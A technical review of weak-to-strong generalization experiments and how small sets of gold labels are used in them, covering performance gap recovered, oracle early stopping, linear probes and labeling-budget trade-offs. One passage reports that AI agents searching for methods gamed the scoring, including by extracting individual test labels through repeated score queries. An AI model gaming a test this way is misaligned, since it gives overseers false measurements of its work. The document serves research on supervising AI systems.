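# Adding a few gold labels to weak-to-strong training: what the experiments report

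## How weak-to-strong experiments work and where gold labels enter

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model learns a task from a less capable model's labels and ends up better at the task than the model that produced them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the term in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) because people may someday have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot reliably check. They simulated this problem with existing models, using a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the more capable system. The experimenters know the correct answers, so they can measure how much of the large model's ability the small model's poor labels bring out.

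Researchers call these correct answers ground truth, or gold labels. In the original experiment, the large model trains on them only in a comparison run. Several later experiments allow a limited number of them. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, argue for this on grounds of cost. Someone paying for labels has to trade quantity against quality, and Burns and colleagues had not tried spending part of a budget on fewer, better labels. How much a few gold labels can help depends a good deal on where in the experiment they are used.

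### The three training runs

The experiment starts with a small pretrained model, one trained on a large body of general text but not on the task itself. The experimenters finetune it (train it further) on examples with gold labels to produce the weak supervisor. They then record its predictions on new examples. These predictions, some of which are wrong, are the weak labels.

Next, a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, trains on the fresh examples with the weak labels. The procedure is called naive weak training if it uses the ordinary loss and doesn't correct for bad labels. The loss is the error score that training reduces.

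Finally, researchers train another copy of the large model on gold labels for comparison. Its score, called the strong ceiling, estimates how well the large model can do the task with error-free supervision.

EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, divides the data into four portions. The supervisor trains on one portion with gold labels, and the student trains on another with weak labels from the supervisor. In the standard version, the experimenters decide when to stop training the student using a validation portion, which also has weak labels. They score every model on the test portion, which has gold labels.

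Training rewards the student for reproducing the supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, and a student that copied them perfectly would do no better than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues argue that the student can do better because a large pretrained model already has a good internal representation of many tasks, so the weak labels only need to indicate which task to perform. The supervisor's particular mistakes may also be harder to learn than the task itself.

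### Performance gap recovered

The usual score is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the ceiling model 80% and the student 72%. The student has closed 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so its PGR is 60%. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0%, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 100%.

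PGR divides by the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the same gain in accuracy raises PGR more when the gap is small. In the example, one more point of accuracy takes the student to 73% and raises PGR from 60% to 65%. If the supervisor instead scores 76% and the ceiling stays at 80%, a student at 78.4% also has a PGR of 60%, but one more point of accuracy raises it to 85%. On a test of 1,000 questions, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. With a gap of 4 points, an error of that size in the student's score alone shifts PGR by about 30 points. The supervisor and ceiling scores are also noisy.

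Published gaps often lie between these two cases. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the supervisor scored 83.8% on SciQ, a set of science questions, and the ceiling model scored 93.4%, so one point of student accuracy changes PGR by a little over 10 points. At the extreme, EleutherAI dropped four datasets as uninformative because the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999 for area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect ranking.

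Small gaps also distort averages of the ratio. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which used the same kind of ratio in a related experiment, warns that its values are noisy and can grow without limit as the floor and ceiling approach each other. It therefore averages the scores first and then takes the ratio. In a hypothetical case, a student gains 10 points of a 20-point gap on one dataset and 2 points on another where the measured gap is 1. Averaging the two ratios, 50% and 200%, gives 125%, while dividing the total gain by the total gap gives 57%.

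PGR also ignores the student's score before training, because it measures progress from the supervisor's score. This matters whenever a large model is already good at the task. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) makes this point and measures the student's initial accuracy separately. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) use a ratio they call recovery, which replaces the supervisor's score with the untrained student's. The two ratios differ greatly in one of their multiple-choice experiments. The supervisor scored 43.1%, and the student scored 73.8% before any training, 74.7% after naive weak training, and 81.2% when trained on gold labels instead. Recovery is 12%, while PGR computed from the same scores is 83%, nearly all of which reflects ability the student had before weak training.

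### The starting point in 2023

Burns and colleagues ran the experiment on three kinds of task, using models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. For the first, they converted 22 public language datasets, covering subjects such as commonsense reasoning, ethics and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. In the second, chess puzzles, the model must produce the best next move. In the third, reward modeling, the model predicts which of two chatbot responses a human labeler preferred, using OpenAI's own ChatGPT data. Developers use such a model to score a chatbot's answers during later training. The gold labels for reward modeling differ from the others because they record a person's choice rather than a fact about a chess position or a science question.

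| Task family | Gold labels used to train the supervisor | PGR from naive weak training |
|---|---|---|
| 22 binary language datasets | Half of each dataset | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | 50,000 puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; can exceed 40% when supervisor and student are close in size |
| ChatGPT reward modeling | Half of the comparisons | Roughly 10%; almost never above 20% |

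Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting. PGR rose with student size on the language datasets, but fell with student size on chess when the supervisor was held fixed. Finetuning on labels from very weak supervisors even made some chess students worse than they were before finetuning.

Newer experiments can produce lower figures than these. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built test sets for chat preferences, mathematics and code, and tried to make them resistant to shortcuts. Most of their hand-tuned baselines reached a PGR of only about 20%.

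### The competitor that needs no gold labels

Anyone who proposes to spend gold labels has to beat methods that use none, and the best known of these is the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues. It changes the target that the student trains towards. In place of the weak label alone, the target becomes a blend:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1

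If the supervisor gives a statement a 40% chance of being true and the student gives it 80%, the student's prediction rounds to 1. With α, the weight on the student's rounded prediction, at 0.5, the blended target is 0.7. Training towards this target keeps the student's answer at "true", whereas the weak label alone would pull it towards "false". α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, which gives the student time to learn what the task is before its own predictions affect the target. It ends at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

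This raised median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It did slightly worse than naive training for smaller students, and later attempts with smaller open models produced little or no reliable gain.

The method relies on some knowledge of the answers, though this is a much lighter use of gold labels than training on them. It adjusts the rounding cutoff so that exactly half of each batch counts as true, which suits datasets that the experimenters had balanced beforehand. They also tuned their methods' settings on smaller models and 8 of the 22 datasets.

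### Where gold labels can enter

The least demanding way to use gold labels is to choose among models that weak training has already produced. Training saves copies of the student at successive moments, called checkpoints, and researchers can use a small gold set to pick the best one. Burns and colleagues tried this as a diagnostic, using the test labels, and called it cheating. This kind of selection can't yield a student better than the best checkpoint.

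Gold labels can also change the student. One way is to train the student on weak labels, then freeze all but its linear last layer and fit that layer to gold examples. A more thorough way is sequential finetuning, which trains the whole student on weak labels and then on gold labels. This is the usual form of mixing, which means using both kinds of label to train one model. Mallen and Belrose study it by varying how they split a fixed budget between weak and gold labels.

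Other methods leave the student's training procedure unchanged and use the gold labels to judge which weak labels are right. They train a separate model, called a correctness predictor, to estimate whether a given weak label is correct, using examples with known answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues train theirs on the supervisor's internal activations and then apply it to questions without gold labels. Its scores can be used for filtering, which keeps only the labels judged reliable, or for reweighting, which keeps every label but gives higher-scoring ones more influence on training. They concentrate on filtering. Filtering by the supervisor's own confidence requires no gold labels, and Burns and colleagues tested this by keeping only the most confident 5% to 20% of weak labels in each class. It helped only when the labels were very poor, around 60% accurate, and the benefit was gone by 70% to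 80% accuracy. A predictor trained on gold labels therefore has to find errors that the supervisor's confidence does not reveal.

Calibration adjusts a supervisor's stated confidences to match its record, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. With several supervisors, experimenters also have to decide how much to trust each one. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, set those weights using gold labels, which they call anchors. They argue that a supervisor's own accuracy is a poor guide, because a student passes on some kinds of error and filters out others.

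Gold labels enter least visibly through the choice of method. A researcher who tries ten training recipes, scores each against gold labels and reports the best one has used those labels, even if no model trained on them. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked results against ground truth many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks. The problem became severe in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, who had AI agents search for better methods and let them request unlimited PGR scores. By their own account, this turned the test set into a validation set. One agent trained with many random seeds, kept the best-scoring model and used it to train the next generation. Others recovered individual test labels by flipping one answer at a time and checking how the score changed.

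### The gold labels already in the supervisor

All of these are additions to a setup that already used gold labels. The weak supervisor learned its task from them, usually from a large number, such as half of each dataset in the original language experiments or 8,000 examples in Mallen and Belrose. The largest labeling budget in Mallen and Belrose's comparison of methods would buy about 4,100 gold labels, roughly half as many as the supervisor was trained on, and it doesn't include the supervisor's 8,000. Leaving those out is defensible if the small model is only a stand-in for a person, who would already have whatever competence they bring to the task. If the goal is a method for training models, the budget omits most of the gold labels required. The multiple-choice experiments of Uzunoğlu and colleagues are a partial exception, since the small model labels questions without finetuning on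 the task, but the correctness predictor still needs gold labels.

If gold labels are available, experimenters could skip the weak supervisor and train the strong model directly on them. Without this gold-only baseline, readers can't tell whether the weak labels contributed to a good result from combining them with a few gold ones. PGR doesn't provide that comparison, because neither end of its scale is a strong model trained on only the small gold set.

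In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) train the strong model directly on the small labeled set that trained the weak supervisor, then divide its error by the error of the student trained on the supervisor's labels. When this "outperforming ratio" is below 1, training directly on the gold labels is more accurate and takes less compute.

Their theory of linear regression shows how PGR can be respectable despite such a failure. Suppose the supervisor relies on 200 features of the data and the student on 100, with 300 gold labels and 10,000 weak ones, and noise in the gold labels is the only source of error. The student inherits the supervisor's errors in the features they share and averages out most of the rest. If they share 90 features, the formulas give errors of 2.02 for the supervisor, 0.92 for the student and 0.01 for the ceiling, in units of the label noise. PGR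 is 55%, but the gold-only model has an error of 0.50, lower than the student's. If they share only 10 features, the student's error drops to 0.12, well below the gold-only model's. Their simulations with the same feature counts agree with the theory. At high overlap, the student beat its supervisor but not the gold-only model. At low overlap, it beat both for a moderate number of gold labels, but with more gold labels the gold-only model was ahead again.

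The language-model experiments in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) use one set of 4,000 gold examples both to finetune the base models and to set the strong ceiling, and a separate 4,000 examples for the weak labels. The ceiling is therefore a gold-only baseline, so any PGR under 100% means that the strong model would have done better trained directly on the gold labels.

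Li and Cai work out when weak supervisors and gold labels together are guaranteed to beat gold labels alone, again for a simplified linear student. The gold labels must be few compared with the effective dimension of the task, roughly the number of separate quantities a learner must estimate, and the best combination of supervisors must capture most of what there is to learn. A strong pretrained model can make the first condition hard to meet, since very few examples may be enough to elicit what it learned in pretraining. When Mallen and Belrose finetuned GPT-4o-mini on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, OpenAI's required minimum of ten gold examples was enough for 92% accuracy, and they found no budget at which weak labels were worth buying.

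## The 2023 OpenAI study: gold labels for choosing a checkpoint and fitting a last layer

Burns and colleagues used gold labels on top of weak training in two experiments. In one, they measured how much accuracy a student loses by learning its supervisor's mistakes. In the other, they looked at how weak training changes the student's internal representation of a task. Neither experiment was designed to show what a small number of gold labels can do, but the results give a rough idea of what gold labels could add if researchers used them only to choose a checkpoint or to fit the last layer.

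### Why students get worse during training

Burns and colleagues tracked each student's accuracy on the gold test labels during training. Accuracy usually rose throughout when the supervisor and student were close in size. When the student was much larger, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of the first epoch (one full pass through the training examples).

That is early for overfitting, which usually means that a network memorizes individual training examples, including the wrongly labeled ones. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), networks can fit arbitrary labels only after many iterations, and early stopping, which means ending training before that point, is crucial when labels are noisy. But a student partway through its first epoch has seen each example at most once, so memorization can't explain much of the decline. The student is learning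 a general rule for predicting its supervisor's labels, and the rule carries over to new questions. If the supervisor tends to accept long answers, for instance, every new example gives the student a little more evidence of that tendency. With unlimited data, the student would end up reproducing its supervisor exactly.

EleutherAI has a Bayesian explanation for why the student doesn't imitate the supervisor from the start. The weak labels fit the supervisor's heuristics better than they fit the truth, but pretraining has given the student a strong prior in favor of the truth. On this view, it takes many examples to pull the student towards those heuristics. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves something similar in a theoretical model with abundant data. At some point early in that model's training, the student fits every correctly labeled example while its training loss is still large.

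How soon the decline begins depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Burns and colleagues made several artificial sets of labels, each with the same error rate as a real supervisor. When they put the errors on the longest prompts, students learned them much faster than they learned a real supervisor's errors. When they put the errors on random examples, students often kept improving throughout training, since the errors had no pattern to learn. Choosing a good stopping point therefore helps most when the supervisor's mistakes are easy to predict.

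The decline is measured from the student's own best score. Even without early stopping, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students. Models from outside OpenAI also overfit to weak labels. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found significant overfitting in three series of language models on two mathematical benchmarks.

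### What the best checkpoint was worth

Burns and colleagues measured the damage by comparing the checkpoint they would otherwise have used with the one that had the highest accuracy on the gold test labels.

| Setting | Compared with | Gain in PGR from gold-label stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Final checkpoint | About 15 points |
| Language datasets | Checkpoint chosen on weak labels | About 10 points |
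| Language datasets, large gap in model size, naive training | Checkpoint chosen on weak labels | About 15 points |
| Language datasets, large gap in model size, confidence loss | Checkpoint chosen on weak labels | About 5 points |
| Reward modeling | Final checkpoint | About 5 points |

On the language datasets, the standard procedure already used weak labels on a validation set to decide when to stop training, so the 10-point gain is the better estimate of what gold labels add. Weak-label stopping recovers only about 5 of the 15 points, probably because a student that gets better at imitating its supervisor also scores better on the validation set's weak labels, so the score doesn't show when to stop.

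Gold labels help less when the student is trained with the confidence loss, which reduces overfitting without them. When the gap in model size is large, this loss cuts the benefit of gold-label early stopping from about 15 points to about 5. For chess, the OpenAI researchers trained for five epochs without early stopping and reported no gain from gold-label early stopping.

The reward modeling gain is small when measured in accuracy. Accuracy on this task ranged from roughly 60% for the weakest models to 72% for the strongest, so even with a 12-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, a gain of 5 points of PGR is only 0.6 points of accuracy.

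### Generative finetuning for reward models

Burns and colleagues got a much higher PGR on reward modeling when they combined gold-label stopping with generative finetuning, an extra stage before weak training in which the student learns to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations in the dataset. The aim is to make the difference between good and bad responses more prominent inside the model. The student sees all the responses, including those that people ranked worst, but not the rankings, so this stage uses no gold labels. It may still give the student some outside help, because people or stronger models wrote some of the responses.

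Generative finetuning also improves models trained on gold labels, so the researchers gave the ceiling model the same extra stage. PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 points when measured against this higher ceiling. When they also used gold labels to decide when to stop training, PGR reached roughly 30% to 40%, compared with about 10% for naive training. That would make reward modeling competitive with the other two task families.

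The gold labels used for stopping probably explain only a small part of this increase. If they add about 5 points here too, most of the improvement came from text without preference labels. A researcher without those gold labels could still have gotten that part of the improvement.

### Why this counts as cheating

In OpenAI's announcement of the study, Burns and colleagues listed "optimal early stopping" among several "signs of life". In the paper, however, they wrote that the procedure "cheats" (their quotation marks) and that a stopping rule based on gold labels is not a valid method, because nobody would have those labels in the future that the experiment simulates. The conference version calls the procedure "oracle" early stopping, and Burns and colleagues recommend looking for stopping rules that don't need gold labels.

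Burns and colleagues used the same test labels to choose the best checkpoint and to measure its accuracy. This tends to overstate the accuracy, because chance affects every measurement and the highest of several scores is likely to have benefited from it. They acknowledge in a footnote that their best accuracies may be slightly too high for this reason.

Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, any two give different answers on 10% of questions, and the test has 10,000 questions, the default in the code that Burns and colleagues released. On average, the highest-scoring checkpoint will then appear about a third of a point more accurate than it is. With a gap of 12 points, that adds about 3 points of PGR, more than half of the gain reported for reward modeling. Taking the median over many pairs of models doesn't remove the error, because the error tends to raise the best score for every pair.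 Burns and colleagues don't report how many comparisons their reward modeling test contained, so the real error could be larger or smaller. The steady declines they observed for much larger students are hard to explain by luck alone.

Researchers could solve the statistical problem by choosing the checkpoint on a small, separate gold validation set and reporting its accuracy on the test set. The gain would then be a fair estimate of what the procedure achieves. It would probably also be smaller, since a small validation set won't always identify the best checkpoint.

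Researchers disagree about whether such a set could exist in the situation the experiment simulates. *Intersection of Parallels as an Early Stopping Criterion* (2022) repeats the objection that an accurately labeled validation set is unrealistic when the training labels are noisy, and proposes a stopping rule that uses no validation set. EleutherAI argues that people supervising a superhuman model would need some such set anyway, because they would have to verify that the model generalized as they hoped, and that requires a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

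The set also loses value if researchers consult it too often. Wen and colleagues found that only a very tight limit on scoring requests, such as ten over hundreds of hours of work, stopped their AI agents from exploiting the scores.

### How finely a small gold set can rank checkpoints

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n examples is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy near 80%, the error is about 4.0 percentage points with 100 gold examples and 1.3 with 1,000.

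Comparing two checkpoints on the same examples is more precise, because only the questions that exactly one checkpoint gets right affect the difference. If these make up 10% of the set, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.10/n). The table applies this formula to accuracy differences of 2 points and 0.6 points. The first equals 10 points of PGR when supervisor and ceiling are 20 points apart, and the second is the reward modeling gain calculated above.

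| Gold examples | Standard error of one accuracy | Standard error of the difference | Chance of ranking a 2-point difference correctly | Chance of ranking a 0.6-point difference correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 3.2 points | 74% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 1.0 point | 98% | 73% |

With 100 gold examples, choosing between two reward modeling checkpoints that differ by 0.6 points is not much better than chance. Shrinking the standard error to half that difference would take about 11,000 examples.

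Using gold labels to choose a checkpoint looks more promising on the language datasets. Neighboring checkpoints tend to have similar accuracy, so many wrong choices lose little, and the main goal is to avoid a student that has badly overfitted. The 15-point loss of PGR by the end of training equals 3 points of accuracy when the gap is 20 points. With 100 gold examples, one would choose the best checkpoint over the final one about 83% of the time, and with 1,000, almost always. These figures compare only two checkpoints, and with more candidates, it is more likely that a mediocre one will score well by luck.

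Burns and colleagues didn't try a small gold validation set, so their 10-point gain over weak-label stopping is best read as an upper limit on what such a set could gain by choosing among the same checkpoints. A hundred labels might achieve a fair part of that gain on language tasks, but probably very little of the smaller gain on reward modeling.

### Fitting the last layer

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, and predicts an answer from them. The experimenters freeze the model, record its activations h for each example and fit a logistic regression:

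probability that the answer is "true" = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ converts any number into a probability. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, so the labels can't change the activations the probe takes as input. Burns and colleagues used the activations just before the network's output layer, so fitting the probe amounts to replacing the model's last layer.

The OpenAI researchers compared several ways of training on a subset of the language datasets. A probe fitted to gold labels on the base model, without any finetuning, averaged 72% accuracy. Finetuning the model on weak labels before fitting the gold-label probe raised the average to 78%. Finetuning the whole model on gold labels gave 82%.

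The 78% was also noticeably better than the result of naive weak training. A weakly trained student already has a linear last layer, fitted to the weak labels with the rest of the model. Replacing that layer corrected some of the student's mistakes, so the activations must have contained information that the old layer used badly. Burns and colleagues compare this with work by Kirichenko and colleagues on misleading cues in training data, in which models finetuned on biased labels gave biased answers, but a linear classifier could still recover the intended concept from their activations.

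Burns and colleagues say the improvement from 72% to 78% closes 60% of the gap between the gold-label probe on the base model (72%) and full gold finetuning (82%). PGR measures the gap from the weak supervisor's accuracy instead, so it would be 82% (18/22) if the supervisor scored 60% on these datasets and 43% (3/7) if it scored 75%. They don't report the supervisor's average for this subset, so their figure can't be converted to PGR.

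Burns and colleagues also don't report, in the main text or the appendices, how many gold labels the probe used. The number was probably in the thousands for many of the datasets, which is more than a few. The language experiments reserved half of each dataset for training the student, and a separate probe experiment on the SciQ science questions used 10,000 examples for the supervisors and 13,000 for the students. The code they released takes 20,000 training examples by default and splits them in half, though its settings differ from the paper's.

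If the probe used as many gold labels as the ceiling model, the ceiling model's 82% is also the gold-only baseline, 4 points above the combination of weak and gold labels. Someone with that many gold labels would do better to finetune the whole model on them. The combination would be useful only if it stayed accurate with far fewer gold labels while full finetuning on gold labels got much worse, and the study didn't vary the number of gold labels.

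Fitting a probe to 100 labels is harder, because large language models have thousands of activations per layer, and a linear classifier with more weights than examples can usually fit any set of labels, right or wrong. Whether it finds the right rule depends on how much of the variation in the activations comes from the task. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) warns that a probe can succeed even when the concept accounts for only a small share of that variation. The 78% is compatible with that case, where 100 labels might be far too few, and also with weak training having made the task one of the main sources of variation, where 100 might be enough.

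Burns and colleagues suggest that weak finetuning could also prepare a model for probes that need no gold labels. EleutherAI had poor results with probes fitted to weak labels, but it used activations from a pretrained model that had not gone through weak finetuning.

In one test in the 2023 study, on seven language datasets, Burns and colleagues put five gold examples in the prompt and did no finetuning, on weak labels or gold. Most model sizes did poorly, but the largest models became competitive with full gold finetuning on many of the tasks, which leaves weak labels little to add for those models and tasks. Burns and colleagues caution that the models may have seen many of these tasks during pretraining, which they suspect helps prompting more than finetuning.

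## Weak labels first, gold labels second, on a fixed labeling budget

In the last-layer experiment, Burns and colleagues probably used thousands of gold labels and didn't vary the number. Mallen and Belrose varied it and counted the cost of every label. They gave each training run a fixed budget, spent it on weak labels, gold labels or both, and compared the accuracy of the resulting students. When they bought both kinds, they used sequential finetuning, first on the weak labels and then on the gold ones.

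This is the most direct test of whether training on weak labels and a few gold labels works better than training on either alone. The combination performed best over a fairly narrow range of budgets, and its lead depends a good deal on how well the gold-only students were trained.

### What the budget pays for

The supervisor was Qwen-1.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, and the student was Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion. The tasks were yes-or-no versions of language datasets, largely from the 2023 benchmark. The main figure averages results over five of them, and the results table averages over three: HellaSwag, where the task is to identify the most likely continuation of a short scene; SocialIQA, which covers everyday social situations; and CosmosQA, a reading test that requires common sense. The test sets contain equal numbers of true and false answers, so guessing scores 50%.

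A gold label costs $1 and a weak label $0.10 in fictitious dollars, and only the ratio matters. Mallen and Belrose have in mind problems where a reliable label would cost far more than a real dollar, such as judging whether a complex program has a security flaw.

At each stage, the student trains for at most 625 steps on batches of 32 examples. The experimenters score it at least every 50 steps on a validation set, stop when four scores in a row show no real improvement, and return to the best checkpoint. The validation labels are weak in the first stage and gold in the second. Both training and validation labels count toward the budget, so a run with 135 gold labels trains on fewer than 135 of them. The 2023 study did not count the gold labels it used for early stopping.

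### Three budget regimes

The table shows each method's best accuracy at each budget, in percent, when weak labels cost $0.10. The number in parentheses is the share of labels in the best run that were weak, and the ± figures are standard deviations over three random seeds.

| Budget | Sequential finetuning | With two-shot prompts | With uncertainty sampling | With the confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
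| $17 | 60 ± 3 (1.0) | 63 ± 7 (1.0) | 60 ± 2 (1.0) | 59 ± 2 (1.0) |
| $65 | 70 ± 2 (1.0) | 75 ± 2 (1.0) | 70 ± 2 (1.0) | 69 ± 3 (1.0) |
| $257 | 77 ± 2 (0.9) | 77 ± 3 (0.9) | 79 ± 1 (0.9) | 76 ± 3 (0.9) |
| $1,025 | 82 ± 2 (0.3) | 84 ± 1 (0.3) | 82 ± 2 (0.9) | 82 ± 2 (0.9) |
| $4,097 | 87 ± 1 (0.0) | 88 ± 1 (0.0) | 87 ± 1 (0.0) | 86 ± 1 (0.0) |

The weak share is a fraction of labels, but it is easy to misread as a fraction of spending because each step along the main figure's horizontal axis replaces one gold label with ten weak ones, which cost the same. At a weak share of 0.9, N labels cost 0.9N × $0.10 + 0.1N × $1, or $0.19 per label on average. A budget of $257 then buys about 1,350 labels, of which 1,220 are weak and 135 are gold. The weak labels cost $122 and the gold labels $135, so the best mixture splits the money almost evenly. Reading 0.9 as a share of spending would give about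 2,300 weak labels and only 26 gold ones. The count of 135 is still approximate. If 0.9 is rounded from anything between 0.85 and 0.95, the number of gold labels could be as low as 90 or as high as 165.

From the main figure, Mallen and Belrose distinguish three regimes:

- Up to about $64, the best students trained only on weak labels ("quantity-dominant").
- From $256 to $512, a mixture did best ("mixed").
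- From about $1,024, it was best to buy only gold labels ("quality-dominant").

The table seems inconsistent with the last of these, but accuracy hardly depends on the mix of weak and gold labels at around $1,000. The best run at $1,025 reached 82 ± 2% with 30% weak labels, but those 420 or so labels cost only $42, about 4% of the budget. Gold labels alone reached 80 ± 2% on the same $1,025 budget, which is not clearly worse. Two of the variants also reached 82% with about 4,900 weak labels and 540 gold ones.

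### Why the best purchase changes

When money is short, the choice is between one gold label and ten weak ones. Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, a study of automatically labeled medical images, estimate what a noisy label is worth from the information it carries. For a yes-or-no task with equally common answers and an error rate of η, the value of a weak label as a fraction of a gold one is

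value = 1 − H(η), where H(η) = −η log₂ η − (1 − η) log₂(1 − η)

By this formula, a label that is right 70% of the time is worth 0.12 gold labels, and one that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.28. Ten such labels carry as much information as 1.2 or 2.8 gold labels, respectively, so at either accuracy they are good value at $0.10 each but would be a bad buy at $0.50.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and so cancel out as labels accumulate. But a supervisor's mistakes follow patterns, and buying more labels from the same supervisor doesn't remove them. In Mallen and Belrose's results, for example, going from 650 weak labels to as many as 6,500 raised the best accuracy only from 70% to 74%, whereas the mixture of 1,220 weak labels and 135 gold ones reached 77%. Once the student has learned most of what it can from the weak labels, the next dollar is better spent on a gold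 label. With a thousand or more gold labels, the student can learn the task from those, and the weak labels add little.

*Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used the same two-stage recipe on RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, with weak labels that mostly came from simple rules such as keyword matches. The experiment varied how often the second-stage gold labels agreed with the weak labels. Accuracy was best when about half agreed and dropped substantially when more than 70% did. Gold labels seem to be most useful where they contradict the weak ones, since agreement may only reinforce patterns the student has already learned. If the weak labels are 75% accurate, only about 34 of 135 randomly chosen gold labels will contradict them.

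### Is the mixture better than either kind alone?

The published tables don't list the gold-only and weak-only scores at $257, but we can work out upper limits from them. Each entry is the highest accuracy found at that cost or less, and Mallen and Belrose repeat the table for weak labels at $0.50 and $0.01. With weak labels at $0.50, the best result for $257 was 63%. Gold labels alone can't have scored higher, because the price of weak labels doesn't affect a student trained only on gold labels. With weak labels at $0.01, $65 buys 6,500 of them, and the best result for that amount was 74%. The 2,570 weak labels that $257 buys at the usual price of $0.10 can't have scored higher than that.

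The same reasoning applies to the two-shot variant, which puts two weakly labeled example questions before every question during both finetuning and testing.

| Students trained for $257 | Gold labels only | Weak labels only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | At most 63% | At most 74% | 77 ± 2% |
| Two-shot prompt | 73 ± 10% | 75 ± 2% | 77 ± 3% |

With ordinary prompts, the mixture of weak and gold labels beats gold labels alone by at least 14 points and weak labels alone by at least 3. With two-shot prompts, those leads shrink to 4 and 2 points, respectively.

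The most important change is in gold-only accuracy, which rose by at least 10 points when two examples, costing $0.20, were added to the prompt. Gold-only accuracy also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 10 points. These results suggest that 257 gold labels contain enough information to teach the task fairly well, but that training on so few often fails to make much progress, perhaps because each run starts with a new, randomly initialized output layer. In that case, the weak labels help partly by getting training started, which a better prompt can also do at almost no cost.

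With ordinary prompts, the 3-point lead over weak labels is probably real. Dividing the standard deviations by √3 gives the standard errors of the averages, and the standard error of the difference is then about 1.3 points. With two-shot prompts, the lead is 2 points with a standard error of 2.1, so it could easily be chance. Both standard errors are rough, because three seeds are too few to estimate a standard deviation well.

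The comparison is also slightly biased toward mixtures, because Mallen and Belrose tried several proportions and reported the one with the highest test accuracy, while a pure strategy has no proportion to choose. If three proportions were equally good and each average had a standard error of 1.2 points, the one that scored highest would appear about a point better than it is. That is a third of the mixtures' lead over weak labels with ordinary prompts, and half of it with two-shot prompts.

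### Choosing which examples get gold labels

Uncertainty sampling scored highest at a budget of $257, with 79% against 77% for ordinary sequential finetuning. After the weak stage, the experimenters buy gold labels for the remaining examples where the student's probability of "true" is closest to 50%. The idea comes from active learning, the study of how to choose which examples to label. It fits the finding of Zhu and colleagues, since a student trained on weak labels should be wrong more often where it is unsure.

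The evidence for this method is thin, since a difference of 2 points is only about one and a half standard errors here. The same two scores appear at $257 when weak labels cost $0.01, but they may come from the same training runs, since those runs would still fit the budget at the lower price. Uncertainty sampling has no advantage at the other budgets. At $1,025, it ties with ordinary sequential finetuning at 82%. When weak labels cost $0.50, it scores 62% at $257, against 63% for the ordinary method, and the best mixture has room for only about 47 gold labels.

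Mallen and Belrose recommend training on weak labels first and gold labels second when the budget is just large enough to include some gold labels. They note that the experts can't start labeling until the weak stage is over, and that finding examples the student model is uncertain about may add costs. They suggest combining uncertainty sampling with few-shot prompts but didn't test the combination.

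The evidence for two-shot prompts is stronger. They add 5 points at $65, where the student trains only on weak labels, and 1 or 2 points at the two largest budgets. It makes little difference whether the examples in the prompt have gold or weak labels, though the quality of the finetuning labels matters a lot. The prompt seems to help the student recognize the task, which doesn't require correct answers. Prompting without finetuning scored 58 ± 5% at every budget in the table. It was the best option only at a budget of a few dollars, when there were too few examples to split into training and validation sets for two stages.

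Applying the confidence loss during the weak stage didn't help at any of these budgets. EleutherAI got a similar result with the same two models and no gold labels for the student. The confidence loss did better than the ordinary loss on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was too small to rule out chance.

### Other prices, supervisors and students

According to Mallen and Belrose, the overall pattern isn't very sensitive to the price of weak labels. With a $257 budget, ordinary sequential finetuning does best when 90% of the labels are weak, whether each weak label costs $0.01, $0.10 or $0.50. Accuracy is 77% at the two lower prices but 63% at $0.50, because the budget then buys only about 420 weak labels and 47 gold ones. Cheaper weak labels help most when the budget is small. At $17, cutting the price from $0.10 to $0.01 raises accuracy from 60% to 70%.

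With a stronger supervisor, Qwen-1.5 4B, weak labels alone did better and the advantage of mixing was smaller. This is what one would expect if gold labels help mainly by correcting the supervisor's mistakes.

Making the student stronger also reduces the role of weak labels, but for a different reason, which is that stronger students need fewer gold examples to bring out what they know. In a separate experiment on the MMLU exam, the weak labels came from davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, and were 70.2% accurate. Neither 256 nor 1,024 gold examples reliably brought out what Llama-3 8B knew, but either amount brought out most of what Llama-3 70B knew. GPT-4o-mini needed so few gold examples that weak labels were never worth buying.

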